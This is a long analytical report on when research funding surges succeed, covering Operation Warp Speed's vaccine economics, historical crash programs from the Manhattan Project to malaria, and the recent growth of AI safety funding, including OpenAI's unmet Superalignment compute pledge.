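|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Killed virus | 28.8% | 28.8 | 28.8% |
| 2nd | Viral vector | 28.8% | 19.6 | 48.4% |
| 3rd | mRNA | 21.6% | 10.0 | 58.4% |
| 4th | Killed virus | 28.8% | 7.4 | 65.8% |
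| 5th | Protein | 18.4% | 5.0 | 70.8% |
| 10th | Viral vector | 18.4% | 1.4 | 82.1% |
| 15th | DNA | 9.2% | 0.5 | 85.8% |
| 20th | Protein | 13.2% | 0.2 | 87.3% |

Returns diminish quickly, but a twentieth vaccine candidate could still be worth funding. The pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, so raising the chance of getting a vaccine by 0.2 percentage points is worth $52 million (0.002 × $26 billion) for each day of harm the vaccine would prevent. Operation Warp Speed spent an average of $3 billion per candidate. At that price, the twentieth would pay for itself if a vaccine prevented the equivalent of 58 days of harm.

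Whether a larger vaccine program would have been worth its cost depends heavily on the estimate of the pandemic's harm. Athey and colleagues compare programs of five and fifteen vaccines, in which every company builds enough capacity to vaccinate the whole country within three months. The larger program costs $124 billion more and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. They value vaccinating people three months sooner at $1.6 trillion, so the higher chance of success is worth $240 billion. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) makes more cautious assumptions about harm and values its recommended program at $557 billion for the United States. At that value, the 15 points would be worth $84 billion, less than the $124 billion they cost. The paper still recommends backing 27 candidates, but with smaller factories for the weaker ones, at a little over three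 times what Operation Warp Speed spent.

Six vaccines with roughly a one-in-four chance each would produce one or two successes on average, but four succeeded in the United States, and AstraZeneca's went into wide use abroad. Either these probabilities were too low or the program was lucky, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. If the true chances were much higher, adding a tenth or twentieth candidate was less valuable than the table suggests, and building more factories for the leading ones was more valuable.

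### Why underspending was the bigger risk

D'Souza and colleagues describe the sponsor's problem as keeping the sum of two losses as small as possible:

total loss = program spending + expected harm from the pandemic

A sponsor unsure of the right budget should choose a high one, because spending too little risks ending up with no vaccine, which would cost far more than the money lost by spending too much. Dropping the fifth candidate in the table would have saved about $3 billion but reduced the chance of success by 5 percentage points, a loss worth about $28 billion even on the cautious estimate of harm. This reasoning applies only while extra money still improves the chance of success. It would not have applied to an HIV vaccine program in the 1980s, which could have spent far more without getting a vaccine.

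Covering companies' costs in advance can also be cheaper for the government than paying only for success. Suppose one vaccine has a 50 percent chance of success and another has a 10 percent chance, and each company must invest $1 billion. If the government pays only for success, the first company needs a reward of $2 billion to break even and the second needs $10 billion. To attract both with the same reward, the government must offer $10 billion, so it expects to pay (0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs in advance takes only $2 billion.

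However, a company with all its costs covered has little reason to economize or admit that its vaccine looks weak. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend paying most of the cost in advance and the rest through the price of successful doses. Operation Warp Speed used both methods with five of its six candidates. Pfizer, which made the sixth, accepted a purchase contract but no development money.

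### The shortage of early 2021

By the end of January 2021, manufacturers had delivered 63 million doses, enough to give about a tenth of Americans two doses each. The manufacturers were short of factory space, materials and trained workers. Army engineers helped expand factories, diplomats sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the government used emergency powers to give vaccine makers priority for supplies. At a plant in Baltimore, workers contaminated millions of doses of Janssen's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's.

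Companies also had little commercial reason to build enough capacity. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires 12 times the capacity. Deadlines do not solve this problem unless courts enforce them. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union. The EU sued for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total and gave the company more time. Athey and colleagues would prefer that governments buy factory capacity instead of promised doses.

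In February 2021 Ahuja and colleagues forecast when vaccination would finish with different amounts of at-risk investment.

| At-risk investment | United States finishes | World finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | September 2022 |
| Actual | July 2021 | June 2022 |
| Recommended | March 2021 | October 2021 |

The three months between the first two rows come from an assumption about how long factories take to build, so they don't measure what the program achieved. The forecast also assumed that only supply limited vaccination. In the United States, doses were plentiful by the summer of 2021, yet only about 67 percent of adults were fully vaccinated by the end of September. In poorer countries, supply remained the main problem. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, less than 8 percent of people in Africa had received one, according to Glennerster, Che and colleagues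 in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

*Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* (Steele, Couture and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States by the end of September 2021, with a plausible range of 175,000 to 305,000. The true number was probably higher, because the estimate counts only vaccinated adults and leaves out people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. The paper also assumes that the vaccines prevented deaths no better than they prevented infections, although protection against death was stronger.

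Worldwide estimates differ much more. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year to December 2021, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The estimate rises to 19.8 million when based on excess deaths (all deaths above the number expected in a normal year), because many countries recorded only a fraction of their COVID-19 deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that vaccination prevented only 2.5 million deaths over about four years. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and that 90 percent of those saved were 60 or older.

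Much of the difference comes from what each team assumed would have happened without vaccines. Watson's team simulated the spread of the virus without vaccines but kept people's behavior and government restrictions as they actually were. Without a vaccine, people facing the Delta variant would have stayed home more and governments would have kept more restrictions, so fewer people would have died than the model estimates. But those restrictions would also have been costly, and the model doesn't count ending them as a benefit of the vaccines. Ioannidis's team did not simulate the extra waves of infection that vaccines may have prevented, and it assumed that infections were less deadly.

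The lower figure is probably too low. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy center in California, reports an estimate that vaccines prevented 2.4 million deaths in 141 countries between January and August 2021 alone. It would be surprising if the following three years, when far more people were vaccinated, had added almost nothing to that total.

The vaccines were a very good investment on any of these estimates. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they cost $79.4 billion worldwide and returned $60 to $809 per dollar, depending on the value placed on a life. That range uses Watson's estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted. Scaling it down to 2.5 million deaths averted still gives roughly $8 to $100 per dollar. These are average returns, and the cost excludes all research from before the pandemic.

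### How much sooner the vaccines came

Most of that benefit would have come without Operation Warp Speed, because vaccines would have arrived anyway. Pfizer paid for its own development, and BioNTech had support from the German government. Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials on the same day in July 2020, and Pfizer announced its results a week before Moderna. The American purchase contract reduced Pfizer's risk, but the company could expect to sell a working vaccine worldwide. China also approved its own vaccine that December. The program probably brought the first authorized vaccine forward by a few weeks at most.

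Operation Warp Speed made much more difference to Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market. Moderna had begun testing its vaccine in people in March, before the program existed, but it would have struggled to raise enough money for a 30,000-person trial and for factories to supply much of the country. By the middle of 2021, its vaccine accounted for about two-fifths of the doses Americans had received.

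*Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* estimates that vaccinating at half the actual pace would have led to about 77,000 more American deaths by the end of June 2021. Losing Moderna's doses for those six months, with nothing to replace them, would have slowed vaccination by nearly as much. If the program prevented even half of those deaths, it cost less than $800,000 per death prevented at the insiders' highest figure of $30 billion. Federal agencies consider it reasonable to spend more than ten times that amount to prevent one death.

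Agarwal and Gaule compared 222 vaccine candidates and found that American and Chinese ones moved about two months faster than those from other countries. They suggest that early government support, including Operation Warp Speed, may explain the difference. But the two countries also had large research industries, and China had an early start, so the comparison can't separate the program's effect from these advantages.

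### How researchers responded

Agarwal and Gaule mainly studied how much research a disease attracts. Across 75 diseases other than COVID-19, they found that diseases with a 1 percent larger market, measured by deaths and the income of the countries where those deaths occur, had about 0.43 percent more clinical trials. At that rate, a disease with twice the market would have only about 35 percent more trials.

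COVID-19 attracted far more research than this relationship predicts. Researchers started 1,433 trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines in 2020, compared with a central prediction of 150. Depending on the assumptions, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the predicted number. Clinical trials for all diseases combined rose by 38 percent in a single year. Trials for other diseases fell by about 10 percent in the spring and summer but had recovered by the end of the year.

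These results seem to conflict with Myers's finding that scientists need a great deal of extra money to change subjects, but the pandemic gave them other reasons to switch. It threatened their families, closed many of their laboratories to ordinary work, and offered enormous prestige for a success. Public institutions such as universities and hospitals ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, often with little prospect of profit. Sponsors can't count on these motives in ordinary times.

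Trial counts also don't measure quality, as Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge. Many of the 2020 trials were too small to produce a clear result, and many tested the same few drugs. The disease was also new, so researchers had plenty of obvious ideas to test, which may not be true of a disease studied for decades.

### Treatments and later vaccines

Operation Warp Speed had less success with treatments, which received less money and looser management than vaccines. By November 2020 American regulators had authorized four treatments for emergency use, but they had already withdrawn the authorization for one, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, after trials showed that it didn't work. Another, blood plasma from recovered patients, turned out to do little for most people in the hospital. The program also bought laboratory-made antibodies before their trials had finished, but new variants of the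 virus soon made many of them ineffective.

The most useful early treatment was dexamethasone, a common steroid. In June 2020 RECOVERY, a cheap British trial that tested several existing drugs in ordinary hospitals, reported that the drug reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The NIH also ran trials that compared several drugs with one control group, but the agency had no drug as promising as the leading vaccines. Paxlovid, an effective antiviral pill, reached patients only in December 2021. Pfizer developed it from a compound it had designed nearly 20 years earlier against SARS, a related disease. Diagnostic testing went better than treatment, and an NIH program helped bring 32 testing products to market.

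The program also decided not to pursue vaccines that would resist new variants. D'Souza and colleagues think this was reasonable, since a more ambitious vaccine might have arrived later or failed. But Slaoui left in early 2021, the work returned to ordinary agencies, and no comparable effort followed for the next generation of vaccines. In 2023 the Biden administration started Project NextGen, a $5 billion program to develop longer-lasting vaccines and nasal vaccines that might block infection. None of these vaccines had reached the public when the next administration began cutting the program.

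In August 2025 the US health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Their protection against infection fades within months, but they protect much better against severe illness and death. They are also quick to redesign for a new virus, which is their main advantage at the start of a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that pandemics will cost the world about $700 billion a year on average. If that is right, raising one year's expected losses by 0.1 percent would cost about $700 million, more than the cancellation saved.

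## When surges sped up progress and when they did not

The surge of funding into COVID-19 vaccines had advantages that few other surges shared. The science was nearly ready, a trial could show within months whether a vaccine worked, and governments had agreed to buy the doses. The table compares all ten cases on these points and several others. Its growth figures measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

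| Surge | Growth in spending | Science at the start | Success metric | Approaches | Committed user | How it ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime research office | 23-fold in two years | Mostly known | Devices had to work in the field soon | One for radar, two for penicillin | Army and Navy | Closed after the war | Radar and penicillin in time for use |
| Manhattan Project | Over 1,000-fold in about four years | Fission known, production unproven | Purity and amount of bomb material | Five production methods, two bomb designs | US government | Passed to a civilian agency | Bomb in 1945, probably several years sooner |
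| Apollo | 8-fold in five years | Known physics, unsolved engineering | Test flights | One main design | NASA | Cut back before and after the landing | Moon landing in eight years |
| War on Cancer | 4-fold in six years | Causes of cancer unknown | None agreed | Many | Doctors and patients | Growth stopped after 1976 | No early cure, but useful biology |
| Energy research | Fossil fuels 10-fold in five years | Processes worked but cost too much | Rarely any before full-scale plants | Many | None for most products | Deep cuts in the 1980s | Large plants failed, a few cheap projects paid off |
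| HIV/AIDS | 34-fold in seven years | Retroviruses known, immunity to HIV not understood | Viral load for drugs, nothing quick for vaccines | Many | Patients and health systems | Leveled off, then lost ground to inflation | Effective drugs, no vaccine |
| Human Genome Project | 5-fold in three years | Sequencing worked but cost too much | Cost per letter and error rate | One main method, then a rival | Biologists | Finished as planned | Sequence in 2003, probably several years sooner |
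| NIH doubling | 2-fold in five years | Varied | None | Tens of thousands of grants | None in particular | Budget freeze | More research, no clear jump in discovery |
| Malaria | Aid about 12-fold by 2016 | Nets and drugs proven, vaccine science weak | Infection surveys | Three main tools, plus research | National health programs | Growth slowed, then cuts | Death rate halved, then stalled |
| COVID-19 vaccines | From zero to at least $18 billion in a year | Close to ready | Cases in vaccine trials | Six vaccines on three platforms | US government | Wound down in 2021 | Vaccines within a year, and faster supply |

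### The size of the budget explains little

The surge in AIDS funding paid for both a great success and a long failure, so fast growth in spending can't explain the difference. The Congressional Research Service similarly compared energy research with Apollo and the Manhattan Project. In 2008 dollars, energy research averaged about $7 billion a year at its peak, from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. Energy research took a much smaller share of the economy, which suggests a weaker national commitment, but its researchers had as much money to work with.

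The service puts more weight on goals and customers. Energy research had at least three goals: to diversify the country's energy sources, produce something that could compete in the market, and protect the environment. These could conflict, since a plant that turned coal into fuel might reduce oil imports but increase pollution.

The number of approaches a project tried doesn't distinguish the surges that succeeded from those that failed. NASA followed one main design and the Manhattan Project began with five production methods, and both reached their goals.

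Most of the surges also ended suddenly, whether or not they had worked, so the readiness of the science, the committed user and the success metric are more promising explanations for their results. D'Souza and colleagues think sudden endings are hard to avoid, because officials and companies make exceptions during an emergency that they won't keep making afterward.

### Targets, feedback and what people wanted

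When officials talk about a "clear goal", they often don't distinguish between the target they have announced, the metric that quickly shows whether an attempt is working, and the outcome people want. A program can have one of these without the others.

| Effort | Stated target | Success metric | Outcome people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuels | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | None until a plant costing billions was running | Secure, affordable fuel |
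| War on Cancer | A cure by 1976 | None agreed | Fewer deaths |
| HIV drugs | No single target | Viral load, in about six months | Longer, healthier lives |
| Human genome | Three billion letters by 2005 | Cost per letter and error rate, year by year | Better biology and medicine |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 300 million doses, the first by January 2021 | Cases among volunteers, in about four months | Fewer deaths and an end to restrictions |

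The programs to produce synthetic fuels and cure cancer had memorable targets and missed them badly, while HIV drug researchers did well without one. A target can still be useful. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (Institute for Progress, 2023) argues that Warp Speed's measurable, verifiable target made it much easier to work with companies, because each side knew what it had to deliver. But a target for 1987 doesn't help a manager decide in 1982 which project to drop.

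A success metric helps with that decision and can save a lot of money. Suppose ten approaches each cost $100 million to complete, and only one works. Completing all ten costs $1 billion. If a reliable test can identify the nine failures after $10 million each, the whole search costs $190 million, and the sponsor could try five times as many approaches for the original budget. Researchers can also learn more from quick tests, because a decade has room for 20 six-month trials in a row but only three that take three years each.

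### Is a clear metric just a sign of mature science?

A skeptic could argue that good metrics accompany quick progress without causing it, because scientists in a mature field know both what to measure and roughly what to build. Nobody could have measured HIV viral load, for example, before scientists identified the virus. If the skeptic is right, a sponsor who insists on a metric in an immature field will get a number but no faster progress.

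The search for an HIV vaccine supports the skeptic. Its large trials had an unambiguous endpoint, the number of volunteers infected, and showed convincingly that most of the vaccines had failed, but not which immune response developers should aim for. However, each trial took years, so this case can't show what a quick metric would have achieved. Malaria offers better evidence on that, because vaccine developers could get an answer from volunteers within weeks. Even so, WHO did not recommend a vaccine until 24 years after the first success. Some of that delay came from weak funding and cautious regulators, but the fast test clearly did not make up for poor understanding of immunity to the parasite.

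Richard Nelson, the economist who analyzed parallel development in 1959, later studied why practical knowledge has advanced much faster in some fields than in others. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), he accepts much of the skeptic's case. He argues that strong science helps inventors choose promising paths and gives them cheap tests, such as wind tunnels for aircraft and pilot plants for chemicals. Where understanding is weak, he thinks heavy spending on improving practice is unlikely to succeed.

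But he argues that the cause also runs the other way, because people who can run well-defined experiments and get sharp, reliable results are better able to build a strong science. His example is scurvy, a disease that once killed many sailors. Long before anyone discovered vitamins, people learned that lime juice prevented it, because the treatment was specific and repeatable and its effect was easy to see.

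Education is his contrasting case. A teaching method is hard to describe exactly, its success depends on the teacher and the other children, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Methods that do well in an experimental school often fail elsewhere. Paying for more experiments would not remove these difficulties.

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, turned these ideas into rules for predicting when research will solve a social problem. As *three rules for technological fixes* summarizes them, the technology itself should contain most of the link between cause and effect, people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should improve an existing standardized technical core. Vaccination satisfies all three. In ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson point out that the first vaccine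 came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from basic research. People can therefore have a reliable test of whether something works long before they can explain why it does.

Managers also created some of the metrics in the ten cases without needing a scientific discovery. The genome project's leaders tracked the cost per letter and set a limit on errors. In the 1970s the same government that financed synthetic fuels bought solar panels in batches and tested each batch for durability. D'Souza and colleagues report that Operation Warp Speed got companies and regulators to agree on common endpoints for the final vaccine trials. Regulators also cut their review between trial stages from as much as six months to about three weeks, according to the Institute for Progress.

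A metric can help a sponsor find a working approach sooner if one is among the candidates, but it can't supply one. This is why metrics helped the genome project a lot and HIV vaccine developers very little.

### When people aim at the measure

A metric can also misdirect effort. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target. Some measures, such as cancer survival rates and CD4 counts, have been misleading even without that pressure.

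A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a sponsor tests n approaches and picks the one that scores best. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the expected gain over an average approach, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

gain = r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the metric and the outcome people want, and m(n) is the expected gap between the best of n scores and the average score. It is 0.56 for two attempts and 1.54 for ten. A slow but perfect test (r = 1) that allows only two attempts gives a gain of 0.56. A quick, rough test with r = 0.5 that allows ten attempts is better, with a gain of 0.77.

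That advantage depends on the correlation holding. If researchers learn to raise the score without improving the outcome and r falls to 0.3, the gain drops to 0.46, and the sponsor would have done better with the slow test. AIDS researchers guarded against this by also counting illness and deaths in ACTG 320, and the genome project's leaders did so by setting a limit on errors.

### Five criteria for choosing a problem

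D'Souza and colleagues propose five conditions that a problem should meet before a government attacks it with a crash program:

- **Importance.** The harm is large enough for the government to make the problem one of its top priorities.
- **Urgency.** Losses mount from week to week, or the solution will lose much of its value after some date.
- **Coordination.** The work needs someone with authority across several agencies and industries.
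- **A well-defined goal.** Officials can specify the technology they want in enough detail to know when they have it.
- **An inadequate market.** The solution is worth far more to society than its developer could earn by selling it.

COVID-19 vaccines are an extreme example of the last condition. One estimate put the social value of early production capacity at $5,800 per course, while the highest price the United States paid was $40.

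In their view, Alzheimer's disease fails the test despite the enormous harm it does. A company with an effective drug would earn a fortune, the disease isn't infectious, and its basic science may need more work. They would still spend public money on that science and on neglected approaches. Removing carbon dioxide from the air does better because almost all of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, and a government could set a specific goal, such as removing a billion tons a year for less than $100 a ton.

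The criteria are sensible, but they don't separate the successes from the failures very well in these ten cases. Synthetic fuels arguably met all of them in 1980. The problem was important and urgent, it involved several agencies, private investors undervalued energy security, and Congress had set a target in barrels per day. But the program lacked a buyer who would still want the fuel if oil became cheap. Carbon removal could also lack a lasting buyer unless governments commit to paying for it over many years.

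The Human Genome Project succeeded without an emergency behind it, so urgency isn't necessary for success, though it does affect whether speed is worth paying for.

The Institute for Progress reaches similar conclusions and would restrict the Warp Speed model to tasks that are "explicit, narrowly bounded, and achievable without major scientific breakthroughs." The two analyses are not independent, because two of the four people who wrote the five criteria work at the Institute. Both analyses also start from a program that succeeded, which makes it easy to mistake its features for the causes of its success.

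### Can a crash program create new science?

The claim that crash programs rarely generate new science rests mainly on D'Souza and colleagues' comparison of the successful wartime flu vaccine with the failed anthrax vaccine. The flu researchers already knew how to isolate, grow and purify the virus, so they could concentrate on manufacturing and testing the vaccine, while the anthrax researchers had much less existing knowledge to build on.

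The ten cases suggest that a surge can produce new science, but that its sponsor can't count on getting the particular knowledge the project needs in time. The Manhattan Project produced a great deal of new science about plutonium. The cancer virus program contributed to the discovery of oncogenes but did not produce the vaccine it had promised.

Europe's Human Brain Project, a more recent example, set out to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without doing so, although it did advance neuroscience. Many scientists had objected from the start that the technology was nowhere near ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* contrasts it with the Human Genome Project, which also began without adequate technology but put money into developing it first. Genome researchers already had a way to read DNA and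 needed to make it cheaper, whereas nobody had ever simulated a human brain.

### Where the wartime model applies

Gross and Sampat agree with Mowery and colleagues that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to problems such as climate change, but they think the wartime research office as a whole is a better one. The bomb and the Moon landing each required one technical system for one customer. The office handled dozens of problems at once for many different users, who often had to change how they worked before a new device was useful. Radar, for instance, needed trained operators and new tactics.

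On this view, the American response to COVID-19 copied the wrong part of the war effort. The government concentrated on vaccines, although doctors, schools and hospitals also had urgent questions about treatment, testing and how to operate safely. The NIH was slow to shift toward new problems. Gross and Sampat suggest creating a research agency that the government could activate in a crisis, or adding emergency procedures to existing agencies. Their argument is plausible, but a shortage of promising drugs may explain the weaker results for COVID-19 treatments as much as poor coordination does.

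The wartime model fits acute crises best, where losses can spiral if they aren't contained quickly. Climate change develops more slowly and, as Mowery and colleagues stress, solving it depends on private buyers. The wartime research office also dealt with hundreds of firms and dozens of universities, while the United States now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 active research universities. Close coordination may even do harm when time is short and managers have too much to oversee. The historical record is also biased, because much of it comes from people who ran the office and had their own views about postwar policy.

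### Why extra money bought less

Returns diminished in most of the ten cases, but not always for the same reason, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

When researchers are scarce, spending per project rises faster than the number of projects. This happened during the doubling of the NIH budget, when spending on grants grew more than twice as fast as the number of grants. The shortage was more severe during the Second World War, because most of the leading physicists were already on military projects. A sponsor can reduce the problem by expanding more slowly, recruiting abroad or buying equipment instead of hiring.

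Returns would fall even with unlimited staff, because sensible funders back the best ideas first, as in the calculations for COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Waiting solves this only if someone has a new idea in the meantime, so funding basic research may do more good than funding another project like the existing ones.

Duplicated work is a different kind of waste because it can occur while good ideas go unfunded. D'Souza and colleagues describe a model by the economists Hopenhayn and Squintani in which researchers crowd into the most promising areas. Suppose one discovery is worth $90 million to whoever makes it first and another is worth $30 million. If someone is sure to make each discovery, and every team working on it has the same chance of being first, six of eight teams will pursue the larger discovery and two the smaller, since each team then expects $15 million. Three teams might have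 made the larger discovery almost as soon as six, but the extra teams join because they might win, even if they add very little.

This model supports funding neglected approaches, as Operation Warp Speed did with mRNA vaccines. In COVID-19 treatment research, by contrast, many small trials tested the same few drugs. But some duplication is useful. If one attempt fails, another may succeed, and competition can speed up the work, as Celera's rivalry with the public genome project did for both sides.

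In other cases the obstacle lay outside research. Pfizer and Moderna had each agreed to deliver 200 million doses to the United States by March 2021, but they could not make doses fast enough, and spending more on vaccine design would not have sped up production. Malaria programs struggle with nets that wear out and clinics that fail to test children with a fever. Money can help with these problems if it goes to factories, nets or clinics. But more money could not fix the fall in oil prices that ruined synthetic fuels, and the best response was to stop building plants.

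A shortage of researchers and a shortage of ideas can both lower measures such as papers or patents per dollar, and sponsors often have to diagnose the cause from those measures. Larger grants mostly raise salaries when researchers are scarce, while hiring more people when ideas are scarce produces more of the work that was already failing.

### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases chosen for their interest can't establish a general rule or give the odds that the next surge will succeed. Even if only five features mattered, each either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and ten cases could cover at most ten of them. Features also tend to occur together. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all had an urgent purpose, a government customer and visible tests, so their success can't show which of these mattered most.

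Hindsight also affects the comparison. D'Souza and colleagues note that some experts in 2020 put mRNA vaccines' chance of success close to zero, though it's easy to call the science behind them mature now that they have worked. A sponsor has to judge readiness before the result is known, and the ten cases don't show how often such judgments are right.

Comparisons within a single surge are more convincing because the sponsor and the period stay the same. HIV drugs did better than HIV vaccines, solar panels did better than synthetic fuels, and penicillin grown from mold did better than the synthetic version. In the first two pairs, the more successful effort had quicker feedback. The two penicillin efforts differed in prior knowledge, since people already knew how to grow the mold but chemists still had to work out the molecule's structure. The pairs fit the view that feedback and prior knowledge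 both matter, but the problems within each pair also differed in difficulty.

Single cases are most useful for ruling out simple claims. Synthetic fuels show that money and a precise target are not enough for success, and the HIV vaccine trials show that an unambiguous test is not enough either. The genome project shows that a surge can succeed without an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that evidence about such programs is limited and proposes that future ones include a team to study how well the funding is working while the program is running.

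## What the cases suggest for scaling AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what people want. The rest includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use and protecting them from theft.

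### A surge that has already begun

Funding for AI safety research is rising fast. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount.

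The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers 11 funders and counts a wider range of Coefficient's grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Seven others | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

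Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. Large grants also cover several years, so the field will spend less in 2026 than funders pledge that year. But the total leaves out government funding and the AI companies' own research. Funding has still clearly grown. Donors in the effective altruism movement, then the main source of money, gave about $40 million in 2019, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The Institute for Progress's estimate of roughly $100 million a year is now far out of date.

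AI safety research is still small next to the largest funding surges. Chessen and Martell (2025) calculate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took a share of the economy that would be worth about $100 billion a year today. AI safety funding is less than 2 percent of that.

The number of people working on AI safety is harder to measure than the funding. Organizations working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research, but that estimate misses many researchers at universities and in China. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Newcomers are arriving quickly, though, and training programs expect 2,000 to 2,500 people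 to finish in 2026.

### Proposals for a larger effort

The economist Samuel Hammond made the best-known call for a crash program in Politico in May 2023, and gave the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the US government to make the leading AI companies share their plans, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment. The companies would run their riskiest training in government data centers disconnected from outside networks. Academic researchers would get access to large models, and the government would get its own computers for training AI.

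Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to train models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers could find the dangers years early. His proposal was therefore partly a plan to build stronger AI. He chose the Manhattan Project as his model because it tried to master a dangerous technology rather than delay it. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), published the same month, proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would recruit top researchers to work out how to build safe AI.

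The Institute for Progress prefers a collection of separate projects, which it calls the Launch Sequence. It cites Operation Warp Speed and the Human Genome Project as precedents for deliberately speeding up a useful technology. It also warns against spending too early. For example, proving mathematically that all software in critical infrastructure is secure would be prohibitively expensive today, but better AI could soon make it affordable. Until then, the institute would fund ways to track AI's abilities and prepare government purchasing rules. The genome project's leaders made a similar choice when they waited for sequencing to get cheaper.

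The Alignment Project, an international coalition led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives ordinary research grants. In February 2026 the Canadian research organization CIFAR (2026) announced four projects under it that draw on fields such as game theory and statistics. Each gets $165,000 for a year, plus computing power and expert advice.

Others use the same historical examples to argue for building AI faster. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chessen and Martell would rather copy Apollo, and safety research is one of seven parts of their plan. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) proposes that the government help companies build an AI researcher that could make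 ten years of progress in one. These proposals would increase the hazard that safety research is meant to reduce. They are justified mainly by a race with China, and the mistaken belief in a German bomb is a reason to check what a rival is doing before trying to beat it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

One well-publicized surge of resources into AI safety was promised but did not arrive. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

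OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. About 25 people were left on the team at the end. OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research division (Holmes, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received close to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

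The promise was too vague for anyone to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than the team, and it later argued that other safety work counted. Even under the most generous reading, the promised share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two.

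Congress's instruction to spend 10 percent of the NIH budget on HIV lasted about two decades. The NIH had to publish its budget and answer to someone outside the agency who could object. At OpenAI, the executives who promised resources for safety research also decided each quarter whether to provide them.

A promise about computing power would be easier to check if companies published how they use it. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed doing so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would let outside evaluators monitor the figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's estimate, which covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

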